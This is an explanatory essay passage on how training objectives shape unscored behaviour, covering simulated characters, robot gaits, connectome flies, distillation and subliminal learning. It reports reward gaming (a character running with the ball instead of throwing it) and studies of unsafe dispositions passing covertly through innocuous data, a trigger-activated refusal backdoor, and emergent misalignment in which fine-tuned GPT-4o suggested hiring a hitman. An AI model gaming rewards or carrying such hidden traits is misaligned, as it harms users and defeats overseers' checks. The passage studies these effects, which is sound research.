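Peng and colleagues got much more natural movement by scoring it directly. They took recordings of people lasting between half a second and five seconds, and rewarded a simulated character at each moment for matching the recording. Within this imitation reward, the orientation of the joints had a weight of 0.65, the positions of the hands and feet 0.15, and joint speeds and the body's centre of mass 0.1 each. The joint term is

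$$r^{p}=\exp\Big[-2\sum_j e_j^2\Big]$$

where e_j is the error at joint j in radians. A perfect match gives 1, and squared errors that add up to 0.5 give about 0.37. A character trained this way walks almost exactly like the person in the recording, which is what the reward measured.

Some characters also had a task, such as throwing a ball at a target about three metres away or hitting a target with a spinning kick. For these, imitation made up 70% of the reward and the task 30%. The researchers then trained further characters with one of the two parts switched off, and tested each character 100 times:

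| Reward during training | Ball reached the target | Kick reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5% | 19% |
| Task only | 93% | 55% |
| Both | 75% | 99% |

The character that scored 93% on the ball task didn't throw the ball but ran towards the target with it in its hand, which evidently worked better than throwing. The task reward measured how close the ball came to the target, and a throw was only one way of getting it there. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that this character was the best thrower.

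In the kicking task, leaving out the recording cut the success rate from 99% to 55%. The character did worse because training didn't find the better kick without an example, not because of the objective, which would have given that kick more reward.

A model can learn a substitute for a behaviour even when the reward measures that behaviour directly. Each practice attempt normally started at a random moment of the recording, so a character learning a backflip sometimes began in mid-air. When every attempt started from the beginning, the character never learned to flip. It learned to make a small backward hop and stay upright, which was far easier to find and scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.79 for the character trained with random starts.

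How a creature moves depends on its body as much as on its objective. In *Interactive Control of Diverse Complex Characters with Neural Networks*, Mordatch, Lowrey and colleagues gave a range of creatures the same objective of reaching a given place and orientation with as little torque and as little force against the ground as possible. A creature with four fins, placed in water, learned to sweep them as if treading water. A similar creature with wings, placed in air, flapped and coasted. Three two-legged creatures walked, and a dog-like and a spider-like one trotted.

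### Three questions to ask

These cases suggest a test for whether an unnamed behaviour will appear as a means to a reward:

1. Does the behaviour raise the score?
2. Does the system have the outputs for it?
3. Is there a cheaper substitute, meaning something else that earns about as much and is easier to do or to find?

The ball-throwing character has an arm, and throwing raises its score, but running with the ball is a better option. The humanoid has legs, walking raises its score, and in at least some runs the head-height rule had eliminated crawling as an alternative. A text model has no arms or legs, and neither throwing nor walking would raise its score.

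The questions can be put as one comparison. Let J_B be the highest average total reward that training is likely to reach with behaviour B, and J_0 the highest it is likely to reach without it. Then B should appear as a means if

$$J_B>J_0$$

If the system lacks the outputs for B, there is no J_B to compare. A good substitute for B raises J_0. The words "likely to reach" are needed because a behaviour may score highest in principle and still never appear in practice, as with the backflip and the tall hurdles.

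This test doesn't use any facts about the target, such as that people walk or throw balls with their arms. An animal's behaviour can still be informative if the animal faces the same problem with a similar body, because the behaviour may also help the model meet its objective. But that inference depends on the similarity, so one has to check how similar the problems and bodies really are.

### Flat ground and low bars

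A reward that makes some form of walking almost inevitable may still leave the gait open. Several animal gaits suit four-legged robots, for example. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. In a pace, the two legs on the same side move together. In a bound, the front and back pairs alternate, and in a pronk, the robot jumps with all four legs at once.

*Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) trained a single network to produce all of these gaits on command, a method it calls Multiplicity of Behavior. The network trained in simulation, only on flat ground, and earned reward both for moving at the requested speed and for using the requested gait, so its objective specified these gaits. For comparison, the paper also trained a "gait-free" version without the gait rewards, which could settle on any way of walking.

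They then tested the robot in simulation on platforms up to 16 centimetres high. The survival figures below are the average share of a ten-second trial that the robot completed, and power is in joules per second on flat ground:

| Gait | Survival, flat | Survival, platforms | Power at 1 m/s | Power at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting | 1.00 | 0.88 | 24 | 98 |
| Pacing | 1.00 | 0.87 | 25 | 99 |
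| Pronking | 1.00 | 0.82 | 43 | 112 |
| Bounding | 1.00 | 0.82 | 39 | 127 |
| Gait-free | 1.00 | 0.83 | 35 | 102 |

On flat ground, robots survive about equally long with every gait. On the platforms, a trotting robot lasts about 0.6 seconds longer on average than a pronking one. That difference is small, but it is several times the variation between the three training runs (0.01 to 0.02). In training on flat ground, the gaits earned between 88% and 95% of the available reward for keeping to the requested forward and sideways speed, and the gait-free version earned 96%. Although the gait-free version did best on this part of the training task, it was mediocre on the platforms, and at 1 metre per second it used almost 50% more power than a trot.

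The low bar is a clearer case. A human operator got the real robot to crawl under a bar 22 centimetres above the ground by lowering its body. The gait-free version couldn't do this, because it had settled on one body height and nothing in its training had made crouching useful. The planar walker of Heess and colleagues did learn to crouch, although no one rewarded crouching, because its courses had platforms in the way. The answer to the first of the three questions therefore depends on what the model encounters during training as well as on the reward formula.

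Margolis and Agrawal also warn that, as of 2022, nobody had shown that gaits learned from the task reward alone would work on a real robot. Engineers normally add rewards for behaviours such as moving smoothly and lifting the feet high enough, so a real robot that walks nicely after such training is weak evidence that nice walking emerges from the task reward alone.

### A rat's stride and a worm in a fly

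Models of animals bring the question closer to the one about language models, because their makers want them to resemble a particular target.

In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated rat from measurements of laboratory rats. They trained a network to control its body on four tasks: running along a corridor with gaps, collecting objects in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping a ball twice, 0.8 seconds apart. The rewards depended on success at the tasks, not on similarity to recorded rat movements. The virtual rat ran, jumped, climbed and reared up, as rats do. Its exact movements differed from those of real rats, but it galloped at about the same number of strides per second.

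Nobody scored stride frequency, so the match is a real example of a model sharing an unscored property of its target. The most likely explanation is that the researchers gave the model a body with the rat's proportions. A leg of a given length and weight takes less energy to swing at some rates than at others, whatever controls it, so the shared proportions plausibly led to the same stride frequency in both. If the same network had controlled a body with longer legs, the match probably would not have survived.

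In 2026, several projects made a more ambitious claim, that their simulated fly walks because its simulated brain makes it walk. They start from a *connectome*, a map of an animal's neurons and the connections between them. The best-known project is from the company Eon Systems. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes its cofounder claiming "multiple distinct behaviors driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". He contrasts this with a 2025 model from DeepMind researchers, in which the fly's movement came from training with reinforcement learning.

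Whether the brain model produces the walking depends on what commands it sends to the legs. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), a few neurons carry the brain's commands to the body. Two types set the turning, one sets the forward speed, and another extends the proboscis for feeding. The simulated body, NeuroMechFly v2, has 87 joints. A speed and a direction don't determine how the joints of six legs should move from one moment to the next, so something else has to turn the speed and direction into steps. NeuroMechFly v2 already had walking controllers that could do this.

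Digitaltoo also writes that the fly has no hand-programmed behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with that description. The demonstration may show that a model of a fly's brain can steer a walking body. That would be interesting, but the leg coordination would still be built in. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest than the press coverage, calling the fly a work in progress and a first step.

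The earlier brain model that Eon built on had passed a different test. Futurism reports that its developers activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar or water, and the model accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. This success is evidence about the feeding circuit but provides little information about the legs.

The Eon fly also has a separate visual model, which predicts which of a fly's visual neurons an image would activate. Answering the second question is enough to show that this model can't walk by itself, however accurate it is, because its outputs are the activity of visual neurons.

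boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project that simulates all 166,700 neurons in a male fly's nervous system. The simulation is connected to a camera and a small Strandbeest, a machine whose linked legs convert a motor's rotation into steps. The software reduces the activity of the fly's leg neurons to two speeds, one for the left side and one for the right. Because the linkage produces the steps, the machine would walk just as well if a person set the two speeds with a pair of knobs.

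Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined similar demonstrations that followed the release of that connectome and found that most of those whose source he could locate don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly appears to play a virtual-reality music game, said it had been trained too heavily on a single song and made little use of what the fly saw.

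*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) provides the best evidence against inferring too much from a simulated fly's walking. Tuthill and his coauthors linked the connectome of a nematode worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body. Another neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, translated the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, but the researchers call this walking "biologically meaningless".

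Since a worm has no circuits for walking on six legs, the coordination must have come from the trained network and the body. A fly connectome connected in the same way could produce walking for the same reason, so the walking wouldn't be evidence that the connectome is right. To test whether the fly's wiring matters, developers could replace it with a worm's or scramble it, retrain the rest, and see whether the walking gets worse.

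### What GPT-4 contributed to the robot's walk

The same check is useful for the simulated robot that Wang and colleagues got to walk using GPT-4. It may look as though the text model already had the ability to walk and only needed a body.

At each step, GPT-4 received a written description of the robot and the task, followed by the last 50 sensor readings and movements, about five seconds' worth. It replied with new joint positions ten times per simulated second, with the simulation paused while it worked, since it was much too slow to keep up. A simple controller at each joint then calculated the torque 200 times per second:

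$$\tau=20\,(q_{\text{target}}-q)-0.5\,\dot q$$

Here q is the joint's angle and q̇ its speed. If a joint is 0.1 radians short of its target and moving towards it at 1 radian per second, the torque is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The controller makes twenty such corrections for every output from GPT-4. It works like a damped spring that pulls the leg into position, and nothing in it specifies a gait.

The recorded steps in the opening prompt came from a network that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning, so walking was rewarded in that network's training, though not in GPT-4's. GPT-4's outputs gradually replaced those steps in the prompt, and the robot kept walking, even on uneven ground.

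Given the same sensor readings, GPT-4 chose noticeably different joint positions from the network that had supplied the examples, so it wasn't merely copying. It also depended on feedback, and the robot couldn't walk properly when the researchers gave GPT-4 only past movements without sensor readings. The robot was also unlikely to walk properly without the written description, and longer histories helped.

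The format of the numbers mattered a great deal. With the original decimals, the robot never completed a 20-second trial. After the researchers converted all values to positive whole numbers, which GPT-4 reads as single tokens, the robot completed 60% of trials. None of the five other language models they tried could do the task. The results date from 2023 and come from a model that could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

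The dependence on format suggests that GPT-4 did the task by using a general ability to continue patterns. Training on text rewards this ability, and the data presumably included many number sequences. Continuing a sequence lowered GPT-4's loss, though walking never did, and the researchers had written the robot's movements as a sequence.

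## How a student model inherits traits its training data do not show

The simulated bodies learned to walk because walking raised their reward, but a model can also acquire a trait that does not improve its score. The clearest cases come from *distillation*, training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to get a small, cheap model that performs almost as well as a large one. The objective measures only how closely the student matches the teacher on a chosen set of inputs, yet some students trained on lists of numbers generated by the teacher have acquired its preference for a particular animal.

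Trait inheritance of this kind is the strongest counterexample to the argument that matching a target in one behaviour is little evidence of matching it in others. How far it supports expecting human traits in a language model depends on why the student came to resemble the teacher.

### The student that never saw a 3

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a teacher network to read handwritten digits, then trained a smaller student network to match the probabilities the teacher gave to all ten digits. These probabilities contain more information than the teacher's answer alone. The teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse, so the student can learn which 2s look like 3s.

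Probabilities this small hardly affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues made them larger during training. A network gives each digit i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities by

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose only three digits are possible and an image of a 2 has scores of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. At 5 they are 68%, 21% and 11%, so a student that ignored the resemblance to a 3 would have a noticeably higher loss.

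The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its mistakes occurred because its bias for "3", a constant added to that digit's score for every image, was much too low. After the researchers raised the bias, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. They chose the correction using the test results, so 98.6% is somewhat inflated, but a network can't learn what a 3 looks like from a change to one constant.

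*Subclass Distillation* (2020) attributes the result to the probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. The student was trained to match these probabilities, so its loss on every image depended partly on the probability it gave to "3", even though its training data contained no 3s.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, looked for less obvious similarities between student and teacher. They slightly altered photographs to make a particular teacher misclassify them, and kept the ones that worked. These images fooled a student trained without the teacher 44.2% of the time, and students distilled from it 48% to 52% of the time. In another pair of networks, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally, so distillation hadn't simply made students easier to fool.

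They also trained a teacher to give the same answer when an image's colours changed, and it did so for 92.5% of images. A student trained independently did so for 71.3%. A student distilled from this teacher did so for 82.1%, although its own training included no colour changes. A teacher without this training passed on much less of this stability.

Ojha and colleagues suggest that the teacher's probabilities indicate how far each image lies from the boundary between two classes, so a student that matches enough of them ends up with similar boundaries. In these experiments, the teacher and student had different architectures, so they could not have started from the same parameters. But the student inherited less when the architectures differed more. When the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network (an older design for images), the student was no more vulnerable to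 the teacher's adversarial images than one trained independently.

In all these cases the student still classified images, and only the images were new. Inferring anger or walking from good writing requires a connection between different kinds of behaviour.

### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a student model can inherit traits its training data do not show, and called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550. They discard any reply containing something other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune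 a student on the rest without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats.

Cloud and colleagues found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for a few animals, in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They mostly did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also shuffled the teacher's numbers across its replies, which destroyed their order and their connection to the prompts. This sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so how often the teacher used certain numbers could not fully explain the student's preference.

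Nief and colleagues found that the effect can be large but fragile. They generated 10,000 examples per dataset and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. Qwen's baseline rate of answers containing "wolf" was 8.9%. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the rate reached 50.4% at the best training setting. When the same students were tested without a system prompt, it was only 12.9%. Saying that the student "loves wolves" therefore overstates what it learned, because a general preference would not depend so heavily on the system prompt.

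In their experiments, the effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adjustment to them. The effect was strongest for adjustments of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, with plain gradient descent. LoRA is therefore not necessary, though the training method can clearly determine whether the effect appears.

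### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained subliminal learning with a theorem about a teacher and student that share an initialisation. The derivation for squared error takes a few lines.

Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters, and suppose the teacher's training moved them by a small amount d. The student begins at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher's outputs f on some inputs x, which can be anything. Its loss is

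$$L_S(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0+d)\rVert^2$$

Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters at θ₀. Because d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately J(x)d. One step of gradient descent with step size η therefore changes the student's parameters by

$$s\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,d\big]$$

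To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its product with d:

$$d^{\top}s\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert J(x)\,d\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step is either partly in the direction the teacher moved or at right angles to it, whichever inputs the developers chose.

Now suppose that the teacher reached its position by one small gradient step of size α on its own loss L_T, which might measure how often it names owls. Then d = −α∇L_T(θ₀), and the student's step changes the teacher's loss by approximately

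$$\nabla L_T(\theta_0)^{\top}s=-\frac1\alpha\,d^{\top}s\ \le\ 0$$

To first order, the student does not get worse at the teacher's objective, and usually gets better at it, even though it was not trained on that objective.

In the earlier example, the scored and unscored outputs had separate weights, so training one did not change the other. In this example, they share the weight w. The scored output is a = pwx and the unscored output is b = qwx, where the input x is always 1 and training changes only w. The teacher and student both start with p = 2, q = 3 and w = 1, so a = 2 and b = 3.

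The teacher's developers train it on b until w reaches 1.1 and b reaches 3.3. This also raises its a to 2.2, because both outputs use w. The student then trains to match a = 2.2, and nobody measures its b. With a step size of 0.125, the first step takes the student's w to 1.05 and its b to 3.15. As training continues, w approaches 1.1 and b approaches the teacher's value of 3.3.

But suppose the student had started with q = −3 and everything else the same. Its output a would still rise from 2 to 2.2, with the same loss at every step. Its output b would go from −3 to −3.3, further from the teacher's 3.3. The teacher's a is informative about b only for a student that connects the two outputs as the teacher does. In a large network, nearly all such connections depend on the particular values of the parameters, which differ between networks trained from different random starts.

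*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. The researchers added random noise to all of a model's weight matrices and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Subliminal learning became substantially stronger, though the noise hardly changed the model's preferences. The noise added connections between numbers and animals that were meaningless but that teacher and student shared.

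### Learning digits from noise

The theorem covers a single small training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used a digit-reading experiment from Cloud and colleagues to test whether the theorem's prediction holds over many steps.

The network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits using the ten. This training also changed its three extra outputs, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student had the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, without seeing any digits or labels.

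Across 100 runs, the students classified an average of 55.28% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved digit reading. The two pointed slightly the same way in 78% of steps, but the average cosine between them was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. To test whether this small overlap mattered, they repeated the training and removed the overlapping part whenever it would have helped with digits, and accuracy fell to 10.14%.

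The students in the repeated runs matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. The objective therefore still underdetermined the result, because a student that classified more than half the digits correctly scored no better on it than one that performed at chance. Gradient descent from a shared starting point happened to produce the one that could classify digits.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse the same kind of network and trace the whole effect to the shared hidden layers. According to their analysis, a student with more of the extra outputs gains more of the teacher's skill, because each output provides different information about those layers. Random noise works better than structured images because it affects the layers in more varied ways.

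### Teachers and students with different starting points

Tang and colleagues measured how much a shared start matters in language models. They gave Pythia-160M teachers a favourite animal, had them generate number sequences, and trained students on these. Each student had a control trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The gain is how much more probability the student gave to the teacher's animal than its control did:

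| What teacher and student had in common | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pre-trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random weights before pre-training, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The teacher and student have the same parameters at the start of fine-tuning only in the first row. In the second row, the models began pre-training from the same random values, but their parameters have since diverged.

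The last row shows that transfer doesn't require a shared initialisation. Nineteen per cent is far more than chance would produce, and one run gained 61.1 points. But the typical gain was tiny, even though the medians leave out the runs that failed to beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that made the students worse at ordinary text. In OLMo, another family of models, sharing a model gave a smaller advantage. The median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models that differed in both initialisation and training text.

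In a different form of distillation, the student wrote ordinary text and, at each position, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Among the small Pythia models, pairs that shared a starting point had no consistent advantage.

The theorem is probably not needed to explain this. Although the training text never mentioned the animal, words related to it were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model. The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, so part of its training measured the teacher's preference for the animal directly, as with the digit 3.

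Tang and colleagues checked this by removing 43 animal-name tokens from a version of the loss that matched only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. Transfer within the same model fell sharply but did not disappear, while transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M almost disappeared. Most of the transfer from the smaller model to the larger one therefore depended on tokens that the loss had included. Some of the remaining transfer within the same model may also have depended on the loss, which could still have included other words related to the animal.

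### Ordinary answers from a reckless teacher

Lists of numbers make for clean experiments, but developers more often distil from answers to questions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) asked whether such answers can carry a disposition between unrelated models. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one version to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of its task and the other to avoid that risk. On ManagerBench, which tests whether a model chooses an operational goal or human safety, the harm-accepting version chose safety in 25% of cases and the harm-avoiding version in 56%.

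Both versions then answered the same science and mathematics questions, drawn from a pool of 16,364. The researchers kept only questions that both could answer correctly and trained students on the correct answers. The answers contained no harmful requests and no refusals. On ManagerBench the students of the two teachers nevertheless differed:

| Student | Chose safety, harm-avoiding teacher | Chose safety, harm-accepting teacher | Difference |
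|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points |

The first difference is almost as large as the one between the teachers. Granite, made by IBM, is from a different model family than the teachers, so a shared starting point can't explain its result. The effect was also less general than the word "reckless" suggests. Students of the two teachers did not differ consistently in how often they complied with harmful requests. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from a Mistral model, the differences were smaller, and Granite showed hardly any.

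The other teacher would have written a different token at about 2% of the positions in the answers. The tokens at these positions were often ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one. When the researchers left these positions out of the loss, the difference between Granite students fell from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and between Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce Granite's difference and hardly changed Qwen's.

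One plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the student models had all learned from similar human-written text which ways of writing go with which attitudes. A cautious writer, for example, may phrase even a physics solution a little differently. If Granite and Qwen learned the same associations, a teacher could pass on a disposition through those associations without sharing any parameters. The words are too ordinary for anyone to recognise the disposition by reading them.

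Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect in agents, systems that call tools as well as write text. A teacher with an unsafe preference for one kind of action passed some of that preference to its students through records of unrelated tasks, even after the researchers had filtered out anything that showed it. Students of matched teachers without the preference also changed, because of the training format, so the researchers counted only the change beyond what they saw in these controls. The results varied greatly between training runs, so individual figures deserve little weight.

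### More data, clearer traits

If each example carries only a faint trace of a trait, a student should need many examples to learn it. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of the effect usually use tens of thousands of examples.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, varied the amount of training data. They gave each teacher a preference for one of 16 animals or 16 plants and trained students on restricted data from it, such as number-only replies. They subtracted the results of a matched student trained on data from a teacher without the preference, then counted how often the teacher's favourite had gained more than any alternative on a fixed list. The count rose from 2 of 16 animals with 1,000 examples to 14 with 40,000, and from 2 of 16 plants with 10,000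 examples to 11 with 100,000.

With little data, students' preferences often shifted towards something similar to the teacher's favourite. A teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions. A developer who tested a small batch of data might find no sign of the intended trait, or find the wrong one, and then train on a much larger batch that transmitted the intended trait.

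Dong and colleagues kept the total at 60,000 training rows and changed only how many were distinct, because more data usually also means more training, which could improve learning by itself. Students learned the preference better from more distinct examples, as one would expect if each example contained a weak signal and a lot of noise.

They saw the same trend with a more serious trait. When the teacher had an "evil" system prompt, human judges rated 11.7% of the student's answers unsafe after 10,000 examples, 25.3% after 20,000 and 38.0% after 40,000, compared with 3.3% for the control. The results were noisier when the teacher and student came from different model families, but effects specific to the teacher's trait remained after they subtracted the controls.

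### A trait that stayed behind

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared two teacher traits under the same conditions. Some teachers had trained on questions from a benchmark and so did unusually well on it. Others refused to answer whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt and behaved normally otherwise.

The benchmark knowledge mostly passed to the students, even through number sequences. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, students trained on numbers improved by 3.17 points on average. That average makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one student, Qwen3-0.6B, improved by 2.02 points even when its numbers came from a teacher that had never been trained on the benchmark. With the benchmark-trained teacher it improved by 3.54 points, a difference of three questions out of 198. On ARC-Challenge,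 a larger set of school science questions, the same student scored 47.4% without a benchmark-trained teacher and 56.3% with one, a gap much harder to attribute to chance.

For the refusals, teachers gave one in at least 99% of prompts containing the trigger. Their students' refusal rates on such prompts depended on how the students had trained. Some trained on text or numbers that the teacher had written, and others matched its probabilities:

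| Student | Teacher's numbers | Probabilities on number prompts | Teacher's text answers | Probabilities on text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

A student could copy nearly everything the teacher wrote without learning its most distinctive behaviour. The teacher behaved like an ordinary model without the trigger, so its outputs contained almost nothing to learn that behaviour from. In the theorem's terms, J(x)d was close to zero on the training inputs.

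The high figures in the last column come from the most successful of four triggers, which combined common words such as "name", "difference" and "many". These words were frequent in the text used for distillation. When parts of the trigger appeared, the teacher's probabilities shifted a little, and a student matching those probabilities could learn from the shifts even if the complete trigger never appeared.

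### When matching carries an unscored trait

The same algebra applies when the target and the student don't share a starting point. Let r(x) be the difference between the target's scored output and the student's. If J_a and J_b are the derivatives of the student's scored and unscored outputs, one training step changes the unscored output on some input x′ by approximately

$$\Delta b(x')\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J_b(x')\,J_a(x)^{\top}r(x)\big]$$

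In the shared-weight example, J_b is 3, J_a is 2 and r is 0.2, so a step size of 0.125 gives a change of 0.15. For the student with q = −3, the same step size gives a change of −0.15.

A trait passes to the student only if it affects r. The teacher's love of cats slightly changed the numbers it wrote, while the hidden refusals changed almost nothing until the trigger appeared. The effect must also be large enough, or the examples numerous enough, for training to separate it from the other differences between the two models.

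The product of J_b and J_a determines how this difference changes the student's unscored output. If the product is zero, as it is when the two outputs depend on separate weights, the unscored output does not change. Otherwise, it can move towards the target or away from it. If the student starts from the same parameters as a teacher that was then slightly altered, it is likely to move towards the teacher, because it has the same connection through which the teacher's preference affected the numbers it generated, and training on those numbers can produce the preference in the student. Two models that learned similar associations from similar text may also share some connections, though this isn't guaranteed.

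Very large amounts of data can sometimes substitute for shared starting weights. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that a simple linear student, starting with all its weights at zero, recovers the teacher's weights exactly if it has at least as many examples as weights, and so gives the teacher's answer on every input. With fewer examples, it can learn nothing about directions the data don't cover. The result requires the student to be the same kind of function as the teacher, so that one setting of its weights reproduces the teacher everywhere.

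### When the target is a person

The most surprising results about subliminal learning, in which one model learns another's preference from meaningless numbers, give almost no reason to expect a model to inherit human traits that leave no trace in text. The theorem compares the student's step with d, the teacher's movement away from a starting point they share. There is no such d for human writers, because a brain and a transformer do not have corresponding parameters, let alone the same starting values.

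The more general formula still applies, because r depends only on the target's outputs. If a human trait affects how people write, training will push the model to reproduce that effect in its own writing. What else changes in the model depends on its own connections. A model that learns to predict tired people's spelling mistakes need not become tired, just as the actress in Yudkowsky and Soares's example could predict drunks without getting drunk.

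All the students in these experiments had neural networks as teachers, so the evidence about human targets is indirect. The nearest comparison is between models that share little. The median gain was 0.8 points for Pythia pairs that shared neither random weights nor data order, but 2.5 points between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. The effect therefore does not shrink steadily as the target becomes less like the student, and we cannot extrapolate from these figures to conclude that it would be negligible for a person.

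*Imprinting* is probably more relevant to human targets than the number experiments are, because its students learned from ordinary language and some came from a different model family. If those students picked up dispositions through associations between phrasing and attitude, a model could pick up dispositions from people's writing in the same way. That would be a reason to expect a model to share dispositions that people show in their writing and that it can show in text. It would still not explain how a model could come to have anything like the traits that depend on a body or on the brain's particular machinery.

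## How narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning can change a behaviour that never appears in its data if earlier training linked that behaviour to one that does. Such links may explain why students trained on a reckless teacher's correct science answers became more reckless. Researchers can study these links more easily by training a model on a narrow behaviour and then asking it about something else.

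### Insecure code and unrelated questions

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026; first reported in a February 2025 preprint) describes the best-known experiment of this type. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The requests never mentioned security, and the answers were code without any comment. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies it but also lets anyone with access to the computer change the copy.

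As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It advised a user who had had enough of their husband to consider hiring a hitman, and suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take.

GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

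These rates are averages over eight questions the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often the model would say such things in ordinary use. But the fine-tuning loss depended only on code, so something other than the loss must explain why answers about marriage changed at all.

The rate also depended on how closely a question resembled the training data. When the researchers asked for answers as Python strings, the rate rose in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. A developer who tested those models only with ordinary questions would have missed the problem.

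### What the comparison models rule out

Betley and colleagues trained several models for comparison, to test whether training on flawed code had damaged the model so that it might say anything. One learned from secure code, and another learned to stop refusing harmful requests. A third learned from the same insecure code, but this time the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. None of them became misaligned in the same broad way.

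The model trained on requested code is the most informative, because its training answers were the same as the insecure-code model's and only the requests differed. Its results rule out any explanation in which insecure code alone causes the broad change, for example by 6,000 examples of bad programming eroding the model's good behaviour. Betley and colleagues infer that the change comes from the intent the assistant appears to have. Someone who slips insecure code into the answer to an ordinary request may be trying to do harm, whereas supplying it for a class is helpful.

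This comparison leaves open a more mundane explanation. A model already gives insecure code a fairly high probability when a user asks for it, so fine-tuning has less to correct and may just change the parameters less. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model that learned to stop refusing presumably changed substantially too, yet it complied with harmful requests without becoming malicious elsewhere.

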